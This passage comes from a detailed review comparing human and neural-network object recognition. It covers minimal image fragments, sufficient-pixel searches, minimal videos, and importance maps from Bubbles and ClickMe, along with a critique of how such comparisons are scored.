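
| Pixels visible | People's accuracy |
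|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| All (from an earlier test) | about 94% |

People scored slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, even when they saw only 5% of the pixels, perhaps because blue dots suggest sky, and so an aeroplane or a bird.

As in the earlier comparisons, the pixels had been selected for a network, not for people. Repeating the selection with a person would take more than half a million trials per picture. One ResNet18 had classified the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same pictures and differing only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8% on them. Two other designs scored 27.5% and 29.2%. Since even the second ResNet18 did not do much better than people, people's failure is a poor measure of how far human vision is from network vision in general.

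On ImageNet, hiding one pixel at a time would have required about 4 billion tests per photograph. Carter and colleagues instead used the network's gradient to estimate which pixels mattered least, and hid 100 at a time. Inception needed an average of only 9% of a photograph's pixels to be at least 90% confident. The pixels it needed for a pizza were mostly on the table and the edge of the plate. Those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. The team also found a similar example with a vision transformer.

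Across 1,000 photographs, the sufficient pixels were concentrated near the borders. The researchers took this as a sign that the network relied heavily on backgrounds, but that conclusion is doubtful because the pixels' location may depend partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method also tended to select pixels near the borders, while the slower search had mostly found pixels elsewhere for the same kind of network, even though both methods find pixels that are sufficient.

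### Are the datasets to blame?

Carter and colleagues argue that the networks are not simply overconfident, and that the scattered pixels contain real patterns that link pictures to labels throughout the dataset. If so, a network can do well on the benchmark by learning them, and high accuracy on the test pictures will never reveal the problem. To test this, they trained new networks on nothing but the selected 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture. The new networks were nearly as accurate on the selected pixels of new pictures as ordinary networks are on complete ones, even when a different design had done the selecting:

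| Design of the new network | Trained on complete pictures | On pixels selected with ResNet20 | On pixels selected with ResNet18 | On pixels selected with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

The table also suggests another explanation, that the selected pixels reveal the first network's prediction. The new network's accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on its own design. ResNet20 was even more accurate with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected than with complete pictures. The search keeps the pixels that best support the class the first network predicted, so a picture labelled "ship" keeps ship-like pixels, and a new network can learn to read the label from them. The researchers used the predicted class so as not to reveal the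 true class of misclassified pictures, but the prediction was right more than nine times out of ten.

The researchers also tested randomly chosen pixels, which cannot give away an answer in this way. Networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture were right 50 to 54% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, Inception reached 64.5% when trained on a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for complete photographs. The version trained on complete photographs scored 0.75% on the random pixels, so a network's accuracy on so few pixels depends heavily on what it was trained on.

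The random pixels show that very sparse images still carry a lot of information about the label, but that information may come from the object itself. A tenth of the pixels in one of these photographs is nearly 9,000, about as many as in a complete 94-by-94 image, which is plenty to show the shape of a panda. Particular examples make a stronger case against the datasets. If most photographs of pandas also contain bamboo, a network that uses the bamboo will do well on the test photographs but fail on a panda in the snow.

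The training method matters as well as the data. Carter and colleagues randomly blacked out a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but its accuracy on versions of the pictures with blur, noise and other damage rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The network also needed more pixels to make a confident prediction. Averaging the outputs of several networks also raised the number of pixels needed, because the few pixels that are enough for one network to make a confident prediction are rarely enough for the others. The researchers regard both methods as partial remedies and still recommend better training pictures, because training does not discourage a network from using bamboo to recognize pandas if the two always appear together.

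## Minimal fragments in sketches and video, 2020 to 2026

Most of the networks in these searches had been trained on whole photographs rather than small fragments. Other researchers trained networks on fragments, limited how much of a picture each part of a network could process, and extended the search to sketches and video.

### Classifying a picture from its best patch

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, built networks that classify a picture from a single square patch. Each network cuts the picture into overlapping squares of one size, enlarges them and scores each square for every class. The class with the highest score on any square is the answer for the whole picture. The network learns which squares are informative without being given their locations.

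They trained 16 of these networks, one for each patch size from 2 to 32 pixels, on greyscale pictures 32 pixels wide. They began with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but with small patches the networks tended to stop recognising one of two similar classes, apparently because a wheel could belong to either a car or a truck. So they replaced four classes with more distinctive ones.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum distinguish two kinds of minimal patch. A globally minimal patch is the smallest one from which the network classifies the picture correctly. A patch is locally minimal if the network identifies the correct class from it with a confidence above 0.5, but not from any of the nine patches inside it that are two pixels narrower. Locally minimal patches are closer to human minimal images, and one picture can contain many of them.

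With patches 12 pixels wide, or 14% of the picture, the networks got at least half the pictures in every class right. Average accuracy fell smoothly as the patches shrank, but confidence in a single picture usually fell abruptly. In 3,492 of the 5,000 test pictures, one two-pixel step reduced confidence by more than 0.5, and the largest drop averaged 0.62. If confidence had fallen evenly from 1 to 0.1 over the 15 steps, each step would have reduced it by only 0.06. The abrupt drop came at different patch sizes in different pictures, so it disappeared in the average, which makes a smooth average curve poor evidence that a network loses recognition gradually.

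The average picture had 51.5 locally minimal patches, or 20.6 without those that were a one-pixel shift of another. Confidence fell by an average of 0.64 from each patch to the best of its smaller versions. Some of this fall may be unrelated to the missing pixels, because each patch size had its own network, and separately trained networks can give different outputs even for the same few pixels.

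Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also tested their networks on the human minimal images from two of the 2016 pictures, the aeroplane and the eagle. Confidence fell by only 0.11 on average and never by more than 0.30. They suggest that the networks had an easier task because the networks chose from ten classes, while people could name anything. A fragment too poor for people to name might still be enough to pick "bird" from a list of ten. Most of the networks' own minimal patches were too small for people to recognize, which fits this explanation. Giving people the same ten choices would be a simple way to test it.

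### How far a unit can reach

People recognize some fragments by how their parts are arranged, such as when two outlines meet at a corner. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* tested whether convolutional networks can learn to use the arrangement of parts too. Each unit in these networks responds only to a limited square of the picture. The researchers varied the filter sizes to build networks whose last units responded to squares 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, for pictures 224 pixels wide. They trained the networks on 75,471 sketches of objects in 125 classes, on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and on ImageNet.

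A longer reach improved accuracy much more on sketches than on animal photographs, which makes sense because sketches have outlines but no fur or stripes. But a network with a longer reach might just be collecting more pieces of evidence, regardless of how they are arranged. To check, the researchers froze a trained network and fed its features into a second network that covered the whole picture. One version of the second network received the features in their original positions, and another received them in shuffled positions, with the same shuffle for every picture.

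On sketches, when the first network reached only 11 or 23 pixels, the second network raised accuracy more with the features in their proper places than with the features shuffled. On photographs, the properly placed features improved accuracy a little, and the shuffled ones didn't improve it. So the networks had learned something from the arrangement, particularly where there was no texture to use.

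The researchers then searched for each network's minimal images. Each cut keeps 75% of the height and width, or 56% of the area, so five cuts leave about 6% of the picture and ten leave 0.3%. The study reports fragment sizes as distributions of the number of cuts and gives no average. The networks with the longest reach generally had the smallest fragments. The difference between the longest and shortest reach was greatest for sketches and smallest for the animal photographs.

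A network that combines information across a larger area can recognize an object from less of the picture. A piece of line 11 pixels long could come from almost any object, so a network limited to such pieces needs many of them, while a larger piece, such as a zebra's face, may be enough by itself.

The procedure probably exaggerates the difference, however, because the researchers enlarged every crop to 224 pixels. After five cuts, an 11-pixel unit covers less than three pixels of the original picture, while a 227-pixel unit still covers the whole crop. The second networks are a fairer comparison because they all received crops enlarged in the same way. Those with properly placed features had smaller minimal images than the first networks, but those with shuffled features did not, which is good evidence that the arrangement of features made the smaller fragments possible.

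A very small fragment can also be meaningless. The networks still labeled many animal photographs correctly after ten cuts because they had default answers, classes they tended to choose when they couldn't recognize the picture. A network whose default is "horse" will correctly label even a scrap of grass from a photograph of a horse.

The networks made only limited use of spatial arrangement. Even on sketches, extending the reach of the first network's units beyond 47 pixels, about 4% of the picture's area, helped little, and the researchers found no sign that networks used an object's overall shape. Within ImageNet, shuffling a trained network's features hardly affected recognition of zebras or brain coral but badly impaired recognition of water towers and horse carts. Feed-forward networks can therefore learn some spatial relations. The study did not test people, so it does not show whether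 networks learn the relations people use, such as the bend in the outline of a tie.

### Two frames of somebody mopping

Researchers can also remove motion from video. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) summarize their experiments on minimal videos, published in 2020. A minimal video is a tiny clip in which people recognize both an object and an action, but not once it is cropped, blurred or shortened by a frame.

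The search started with clips of actions such as rowing, mopping and playing the violin. The researchers picked a region of 50 by 50 pixels and two to five frames from each clip, and played the frames in a loop at two frames a second. They then made the same reductions as in the 2016 search, and also tried removing single frames. Thirty people described each version in their own words, and it counted as recognized if more than half got both the object and the action right.

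| Version | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Original clip | 94% |
| One step larger than minimal | 81% |
| Minimal video | 71% |
| Minimal video, cropped or blurred | 29% |
| Minimal video with one frame removed | 16% |

The 20 minimal videos each had two frames of about 20 by 20 pixels, or about 800 pixels in all, compared with about 13 million in an original clip. Removing one frame left a still picture. In the mopping video the two frames were nearly identical, so the still lost little except the motion, but people could no longer recognize the action. Motion alone was not enough either. Cropping the frames removed little of it, and people still stopped recognizing the action. They must have been combining the motion with what the frames showed.

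The researchers tested three video network designs. One of them, C3D, was much less accurate on minimal videos than on the full clips. They then trained a similar network to detect rowing, using 25 small clips like one of the minimal videos and 10,000 clips of other things. It reached an average precision of 0.94 on new examples. But it gave 30 clips without rowing higher scores than most of the clips with rowing, while people did not mistake any of the 30 for rowing. This comparison favours people because the researchers chose clips that the network had got wrong.

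On another set of rowing clips, people's recognition fell by 63 percentage points when the researchers cropped or blurred the clips and by 68 when they removed a frame. Ben-Yosef and colleagues report that the network's scores changed significantly less. However, two later papers on kitchen videos cite the 2020 article as finding no difference between people and the model for frame removal. The result for cropping and blurring is undisputed, but the researchers had chosen examples on which people showed a large gap in recognition, as in the 2016 comparison.

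### Kitchen clips from a head-mounted camera

In *Human vs. Machine Minds* (2025), Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues applied the method to 36 first-person clips of kitchen tasks, averaging 2.35 seconds. A computer model had confidently recognized the action in half the clips and failed on the other half. The researchers successively cropped the clips towards their corners, up to seven times, and about 3,800 people typed what they thought was happening. The threshold for counting a clip as minimal was 50%, as in 2016.

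The researchers then tested a different model, Side4Video, on the same clips. It consists of a large image model, which stays fixed, and a small added network, which they trained on 67,179 other kitchen clips. They published a longer analysis in 2026. Five of the actions occur in only the easy or only the hard clips, so the gaps in the two papers can be compared directly. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative gap means that recognition improved after cropping:

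| Action | People, both papers | Side4Video, 2025 | Side4Video, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on | 31.1 | −16.4 | +19.4 |
| Cut | 36.6 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Insert | 40.0 | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| Peel | 38.2 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Serve | 42.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The human gaps are the same in both papers, but the model's gap for "turn on" changes from a clear improvement to a clear drop, possibly because the formula changed. The 2025 paper compares the share of clips above a confidence threshold before and after cropping. The 2026 paper takes only the minimal clips above the threshold and averages their loss of confidence, which favours a drop. For example, if a model's confidence were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 regardless of the crop, the same share of clips would pass a threshold of 0.5 before and after cropping, so the 2025 gap would be zero. But the clips that started at 0.8 would fall to an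 average of 0.5, so the 2026 gap would be 0.3.

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues describe the model's gaps in the 2026 paper as mostly negative, but 11 of the 14 in their table are positive. The claim that the model often improves when people fail is therefore doubtful, though it does improve in some clips. In one clip of somebody putting something down, a crop that stopped people recognizing the action raised the model's confidence from 39% to 56%.

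The actions "insert", "peel" and "serve" come only from the hard clips, and the model's confidence in the right answer was probably close to zero before the crop. Confidence that low could hardly fall further, so the tiny gaps for these actions don't show that the model is robust.

The researchers also scored people and the model against different labels, using one based on other viewers' descriptions for people and the video collection's own verbs for the model. Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Just Enough*, point out possible errors in the collection's labels, such as "turn-off tap" for a clip of somebody washing a bowl. They removed ambiguous clips, but a few of the remaining ones may have seemed hard for the model because their labels were doubtful.

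### The object in the hand or the rest of the kitchen

In the 2026 analysis, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues outlined the active hand, the object it was handling and the other objects in view, then measured how much of each disappeared when a crop changed an answer from right to wrong. Crops that made people fail had removed an average of 24% of the handled object relative to the original clip, compared with 14% for crops that made the model fail. However, crops where the model succeeded had removed nearly as much of the object as those where it failed. The researchers conclude that people depend on the handled object and the model on the surroundings.

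One clip suggests that the model relied more on the surrounding objects than on the object being handled. A crop that kept most of the hand and the handled object but removed 96% of the other objects changed the model's answer from "put" to "close". Another crop left only 3% of the handled object and 79% of the surroundings, and the model still answered "put". The evidence across all the clips is weaker because the difference is small. Crops where the model went wrong removed about 10% of the surrounding objects, compared with 6% for crops where it went from wrong to right. Crops also remove many things at once, so painting out only the handled object or only the surroundings would be a more direct test.

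The model went from wrong to right 257 times and from right to wrong 866 times. As in 2016, the search with people stopped at the first failure, so the main data cannot show how often a tighter crop would have helped them. Stopping there assumes that a smaller crop won't help, which is clearly false for this model. The evidence for that assumption in people is a pilot experiment in which they rarely recovered.

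Two studies of people support the idea that the handled object matters. Rybansky and colleagues analysed the 474 minimal clips and found that people tended to stop recognizing an action when a crop removed the handled object or areas with strong edges. The hand mattered only slightly. Edges mattered more than motion, although the researchers had expected motion to matter more than other simple visual features.

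In *Primed for Action* (Rybansky, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), 36 people watched original and minimal clips while the researchers tracked their eyes. The position of the handled object predicted where people looked about twice as well as the position of the hand. Before each clip, people briefly saw a still from the original video, either intact or scrambled. They recognized 78% of the minimal clips after an intact still and 57% after a scrambled one. The researchers included the stills to test whether context helps people interpret a clip, but an intact still may also have given away the answer.

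### Playing the clips in the wrong order

The team also divided each minimal clip into five blocks and played the blocks in a different order. Human recognition fell below the 50% threshold for 345 of the 474 clips (73%). The average drop was 25 points, compared with 37 for cropping. But in the minimal videos, removing a frame had reduced recognition more than cropping did. The two results are compatible because each block of a kitchen clip lasted nearly half a second and still contained motion, while a minimal video that lost one of its two frames had no motion left.

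Shuffling raised the model's confidence on 60% of the clips of washing, cutting and peeling, but on only 26% of the clips of other actions, such as opening and pouring. This makes sense because washing looks much the same in any order, while the order of events helps to distinguish opening from closing. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that the model makes little use of the order of events. They may be right, but the model recognized only 48 of the shuffled clips, and shuffling could not do much harm on clips that it already failed to recognize in the right order.

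### Models that answer in words

These results cover Side4Video and convolutional networks for images and video. The fixed part of Side4Video comes from OpenCLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, but Side4Video only chooses from a list of actions. A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and can answer in free text. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues leave testing such models on their clips to future work, and the results for classifiers can't be used to predict how these newer models would do.

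*The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark to test how small a letter, shape or object can be before vision-language models fail to perceive it. This is related to the search for minimal images but differs from it, because a tiny letter is still complete and a minimal image is usually only part of an object. A model might read a very small "H" and still not recognize a horse from a blurred piece of its head. In one respect, a search for minimal images would be fairer with these models than with classifiers, because they could answer with any name, as people did in 2016.

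## Do people and networks use the same regions? Comparisons from 2017 to 2026

The locations of people's minimal images overlapped with one network's by less than 6%, but a minimal image shows only that one fragment is enough for recognition. A map that scores every place in a picture allows a broader comparison. Since 2017, several groups have made such maps for people and networks, using different tasks and measures of agreement.

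### Three cars behind the same masks

Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour (2017), in *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, gave people and models the same Bubbles masks. The pictures showed two sports cars and a truck, each in 13 views that differed in position, size or rotation. One group told the two sports cars apart, and another told one of them from the truck. Each picture appeared for a twentieth of a second. Each person saw 7,800 masked pictures, 300 for each view of each vehicle, with enough bubbles to keep accuracy near 75%.

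One model was an ideal observer that compared the masked picture with all 26 complete ones, pixel by pixel. The other was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The researchers compared one layer's responses to the masked picture with its responses to each complete picture, and counted the car in the closest match as AlexNet's answer. They did this separately for a middle layer and a late one.

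They then made a bubbles image for each observer and view, and marked the regions associated with correct answers. If an observer relies on the front wheel, the marked regions from two views should coincide after the researchers move and resize the pictures to line up the cars. If the observer relies on a part of the screen, the regions should coincide without this alignment. They measured overlap as the area marked in both views divided by the area marked in either.

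People's regions overlapped more after alignment in about 70% of the pairs of views with any overlap. The models' regions overlapped more without alignment in 62 to 82% of pairs. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues concluded that people used the same parts of the car across views, while the models used a different strategy for each view.

The contrast is less sharp in their other figures, which show how often the regions overlapped more than randomly moved regions would. After alignment, people's regions did so in 16% of pairs for the two sports cars and 23% for the sports car and truck. AlexNet's did so in 9 to 24% of pairs, depending on the layer and the car. So AlexNet used the same parts of the car about as often as people did. But it also used the same parts of the screen in 7 to 29% of pairs, compared with 4 or 5% for people, about the rate expected by chance. This difference may be due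 to how the researchers obtained AlexNet's answers. They matched each masked picture to a stored copy of the same car in the same place, which favours features tied to a position. A classifier trained on AlexNet's responses might have behaved differently.

The researchers also pooled the trials from all the people and correlated the resulting maps with the models' maps, view by view. Nine of the 156 correlations were significant, and the highest of these was 0.39. Chance alone would produce about eight at their threshold.

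People hardly agreed with one another either. The regions of two people looking at the same view overlapped by an average of 0.017 for the sports cars and 0.029 for the sports car and truck. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues take this as a sign that each person has their own strategy, but it could also be noise. About 5% of places would pass their threshold by chance, and two unrelated maps that each marked a random 5% of the car would overlap by about 0.026. With only 300 trials behind each map, it is hard to tell a personal strategy from chance, and a model can't match human maps well when those maps don't match one another.

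### Bubbles on a face-identification network

In 2018, Xu, Garrod and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, applied Bubbles to a small network trained to identify 2,000 computer-generated faces. The network correctly identified the faces in 99% of new images, which varied in pose, lighting, age and expression. They split front views of the faces into five bands of detail and showed them through bubbles at ten densities, from 200 to 2,000 bubbles, with 12,000 trials at each. For each location, they calculated how well its visibility predicted whether the network was right.

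The finest band contributed nothing significant. The useful regions were the eyebrows and nose in the second finest band, the centre of the face in the third, and the whole face in the two coarsest. Xu and colleagues report that this partly overlaps with what Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin found in people in 2002, but they don't quantify the overlap and didn't test people on the new faces. People in the earlier study identified only ten photographed faces, and a set of 2,000 similar faces may require different details.

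Blurring revealed a clearer difference between people and the network. The network still identified 97% of the faces without the finest band of detail, but only 16% without the two finest. When Xu and colleagues removed one band at a time, the coarser bands mattered more. People don't show this pattern and depend mainly on a middle range of detail, but the human results again came from other experiments with other faces.

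### Predicting people's answers with the wrong features

In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) varied the faces instead of hiding pixels. They used a generative model, a program that builds a realistic three-dimensional face from a list of numbers for its shape and colouring. Changing the numbers always produces another complete face, so people never have to judge fragments.

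Fourteen people judged how similar random faces were to four of their colleagues. In each of 1,800 trials per colleague, they picked the most similar of six faces and rated its similarity on a six-point scale. The researchers also trained five networks of the same basic design for different goals, such as naming the person or reconstructing the picture. For each network and participant, they fitted weights that predicted the participant's ratings from the activity in the network's most compressed layer.

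The best predictions came from a network trained to reconstruct the front view of a face seen from any angle. A much simpler model, which summarized each picture using 512 common pixel patterns, did nearly as well. Its predictions also overlapped, trial by trial, with those based on the shape of the face, which suggests that it used the same features as people.

The researchers then tested it on faces unlike those in the rating experiment. They exaggerated the features that made each colleague recognizable, and also either turned the head by 30 degrees, aged the face to 80 or changed its sex. Twelve other people identified the resulting faces. On the turned faces, the pixel model's answers no longer matched people's, while the best network's stayed much closer. On the aged faces, the pixel model did slightly better than that network, so testing only one new condition would not have been enough.

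A model can predict people's answers without using the features they use. Suppose that people judge a colleague by the width of the nose. If all the faces point forwards under the same light, a wider nose always darkens the same few pixels, so a model can predict the ratings equally well from the width of the nose or from those pixels. Turning the head moves the shadow to other pixels but doesn't change the width of the nose.

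Fitting the weights to people's answers can also make a network look more human than it is. Good predictions show that the network's activity contains the information people use, but the network might not use that information in its own task. Daube and colleagues tried to derive ratings from the networks without fitting, but did not succeed. They also found that one person's ratings predicted another's less well than the fitted models did, so people differed systematically.

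The researchers also had each fitted model choose and rate faces as its human counterpart had. They then used reverse correlation to reconstruct the target face implied by each person's and each model's ratings. The faces reconstructed from the best network were closest to the human ones.

### Painting the parts that matter

Bubbles would take far too many trials to map thousands of photographs, so Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018, *Learning what and where to attend*) collected human maps with an online game called ClickMe. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with the object's name above it, and painted over the parts most informative for recognizing the object. A neural network received only the painted parts and classified the object. The round ended when the right name was among the network's five top-ranked labels, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points for finishing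 sooner.

In the game, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, about 2.4 per photograph. Places that many players painted get high scores. In animals, these were mostly parts of the face, and in vehicles they included wheels, engines and cockpits.

A ClickMe map shows what people believe is important in an object whose name they already know, so it is more like a report than a bubbles image is. Players could also have learned to paint whatever helped the network. Linsley and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the maps correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game in which the partner was another person.

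In a test of the ClickMe maps, 120 people had about half a second to say whether a photograph contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had painted most. The other saw the parts that had drawn people's attention, as measured by mouse movements, when they viewed the photographs with no task. The first group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the second needed the whole picture. The painted parts are therefore enough for people to notice an animal quickly. Choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes could require more of the picture, and the test does not show that people rely on the painted parts when they see a complete photograph.

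### Higher accuracy, less agreement

With so many maps, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, could compare people with 84 networks trained on ImageNet. For each network and photograph, they mapped the network's gradient at each pixel. They ranked the places on this map and on the ClickMe map by importance, correlated the two rankings, and divided the result by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players.

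DenseNet121 agreed best with people, scoring 38%. Among networks more accurate than that, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate one, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly but scored 22% for agreement. BagNet-33 also scored 22%, with an accuracy of 63%. People tended to choose parts of the object, while the networks gave more weight to its surroundings. The researchers found the same trade-off with 200 maps from Clicktionary.

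They proposed a training method, the neural harmonizer, to remove it. For each training photograph with a ClickMe map, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the network's gradient map and puts both maps on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It keeps only the above-average parts, so that the comparison concerns the most important places.
3. It compares the maps at several levels of blur and adds the differences to the usual penalty for a wrong label.

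The network then learns to reduce the total, so it has to name the object and place its gradients where people painted. A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement with people, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. A fourth network's agreement with people rose substantially, but its accuracy barely rose.

Because the method trains gradient maps to look like ClickMe maps, a high score on that comparison is not surprising, even on new photographs. The result does show that a network can match people more closely without losing accuracy, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The higher accuracy also suggests that the human maps contain useful information that the labels lack.

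The reason agreement falls is less certain. Fel and colleagues suggest that the best networks might use valid evidence that people miss, but consider it equally likely that these networks rely on accidental regularities in ImageNet. Agreement could also have fallen because the gradient maps became noisier in newer networks, without any change in the evidence the networks use.

### The trade-off in later networks

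Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of image classifiers and found that the trade-off persisted. Of these classifiers, 111 were about as accurate as people on ImageNet and four were more accurate. A version of ResNet50 trained on images deliberately altered to fool it agreed best with the ClickMe maps, capturing about half of the variation in them. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which made more use of background textures and even of labels and watermarks.

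The same article reports a similar reversal in how well networks predict brain responses. Among networks with up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the more accurate ones were better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. Above that level, more accurate networks were worse at it. EVA-02, a classifier from 2023 that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted these responses no better than a small network from 2019.

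EVA-02 is also the most recent vision model that Linsley and colleagues name in connection with these trends, so the results describe classifiers up to about 2023. Extending them to the vision-language models of 2026 would be a guess. Those models learn from far more varied material, and when a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't compute its gradients. Random masks would be a more practical way to map such models.

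Researchers still use ClickMe as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows the procedure of Fel and colleagues, but its classifiers work on a compressed version of each photograph. To keep the compression stage from dominating the map, the researchers measured how the output changes with the compressed version. This is sensible for these models, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of the 84 earlier networks.

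### Showing people the network's pixels

People's painted maps and networks' gradient maps are different kinds of data, and we can't compute a gradient for a person. Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, avoided this problem by using a network's attribution map to mask a picture, then showing the masked picture to people. This "explanation-masked image" keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%.

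People saw a photograph for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects had been in it. The researchers measured accuracy and what they call consistency, which is the correlation, across photographs, between how often people were right with the mask and how often they were right without it. If a mask leaves the evidence that people normally use, the photographs that are hard when complete should also be hard when masked.

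The researchers first tested the idea on pairs drawn from 11 networks, where they could compare the attribution maps directly, using 12 methods of making a map. For most networks, the methods that gave a pair more similar maps also produced masks that affected the pair more similarly, so answers to masked pictures can reveal something about maps that can't be observed directly.

For the test with people, the researchers chose ConvNeXt, the network whose pattern of accuracy on complete photographs was closest to the human one. The same design matched the ClickMe maps poorly, so a network can have difficulty with the same photographs as people and still score badly on where the evidence is. The researchers made ConvNeXt's maps by averaging its gradients over several noisy copies of each photograph, the method that had worked best on the pairs of networks.

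They compared these masks with two others on 40 photographs. One showed only the object, and the other showed the places that scored highest in a Bubbles experiment on the same photographs.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Best places from Bubbles, at one mask size | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt's best pixels, lowest value at any mask size | 0.84 | 0.40 |

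People were significantly more accurate with the network's pixels than with the regions found with Bubbles across the range of mask sizes. Consistency was also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.07). People can therefore recognize objects from pixels selected for a network, even when only 5% of the picture is left. Carter and colleagues' participants scored 19% on the 5% of pixels that mattered to a network, which seems to contradict this result, but those pictures were tiny, so 5% was only 51 pixels, and participants chose among ten classes instead of two. The networks and the methods of selecting pixels also differed.

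The Bubbles results were a weak standard to beat. The experiment took about 36,000 trials but used only 50 different masks per photograph, repeating each one about 18 times. Repeating a mask gives a better estimate of how hard that mask is, but it doesn't average out the chance differences between 50 random patterns. Using about 900 different masks per photograph would probably have produced a better map with the same number of trials.

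Low consistency for the object alone is also hard to interpret. When people are right 93% of the time, their accuracy varies little between photographs, which lowers the correlation even if they are using their normal evidence.

Muzellec and colleagues also used ConvNeXt's accuracy on the masked pictures to predict which complete photographs people would find hard. It predicted this about as well as people's accuracy on the Bubbles pictures did, and the researchers conclude that the method could replace tens of thousands of human trials. They base this on a comparison at six mask sizes, which found no significant difference but could easily have missed a moderate one. They also report that the predictions were significantly better than those from the worst method of making maps (p = 0.009). However, their test statistic, 1.888 with five degrees of freedom, corresponds to a one-sided p of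 about 0.06. With two monkeys that did the same task, the better maps had a clearer advantage (p = 0.019).

### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison should use the same masks for people and networks. If people view a face through 33 bubbles and a network receives it through 2,000, their maps can differ because more of the face was visible to the network. Using the same masks also lets a researcher check whether people and networks make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right on a random 75% of trials will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of trials by chance. If they match on 80%, their agreement is 47% of the way from chance to perfect.

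The score then needs a ceiling, because no network can match a noisy human map perfectly. Muzellec and colleagues calculate the highest correlation to expect as

ceiling = √(reliability of the human data × reliability of the network's data)

where a network that always gives the same answer has a reliability of 1. To estimate the human reliability, they correlate two halves of the data and adjust the result, r, to 2r ÷ (1 + r), because the full data are more reliable than either half.

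Fel and colleagues divided by the correlation between the halves itself, 0.66. That correlation gives an adjusted reliability of 0.80 and a ceiling of about 0.89, so a perfect map would score about 135% on their scale. Against the higher ceiling, DenseNet121's score falls from 38% to 28%, and the harmonized transformer's falls from 72.6% to 54%. The order of the networks doesn't change, but the published percentages make all of them look closer to people than they are.

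Any map that favours the middle of a photograph will also agree with people to some extent, because photographers tend to put the object there. Fel and colleagues measured this effect by taking the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre and the same for every photograph, and comparing it with the map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual maps better than this average did.

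A researcher can remove the effect of the centre with a partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains between two maps after accounting for what each shares with a third. Suppose that people's maps correlate 0.30 with a map of the centre, and that two networks have these correlations:

| | With people | With the centre | With people, after removing the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
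| Network B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Half or more of Network A's agreement with people comes from favouring the centre, which makes it seem more human at first. The outline of the object is a stricter baseline, because a network could match people by ignoring the background. Linsley and colleagues included a similar baseline in 2018, when they trained one network with attention maps on the ClickMe data and another on plain rectangles around the objects. The ClickMe maps gave better results, so they contain information beyond the object's location.

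Finally, the researcher should make the human and network maps in the same way. Muzellec and colleagues found that a network's attribution maps varied far more between methods than between separately trained copies of the network. Two methods can give different maps even for a linear observer. A gradient map gives each pixel's weight, whereas a masking map gives that weight multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the grey that replaces it.

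| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (gradient map) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Brightness above grey | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Masking map | 0 | 50 | 20 |

The gradient map orders the pixels 1, 3, 2, and the masking map orders them in reverse, 2, 3, 1. If a study used one method on a person and the other on a network, and both behaved exactly like this observer, the rank correlation between their maps would be −1 even though they used the pixels identically.

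The studies differ in how many of these conditions they meet:

| Study | Same pictures and masks | Ceiling | Simple baseline | Same kind of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues | yes | no | pixel matching | yes |
| Xu and colleagues | no | no | no | similar |
| Daube and colleagues | same faces, no masks | other people's ratings | pixel model | yes |
| Fel and colleagues, ClickMe maps | same photographs, no masks | yes, but too low | average human map | no |
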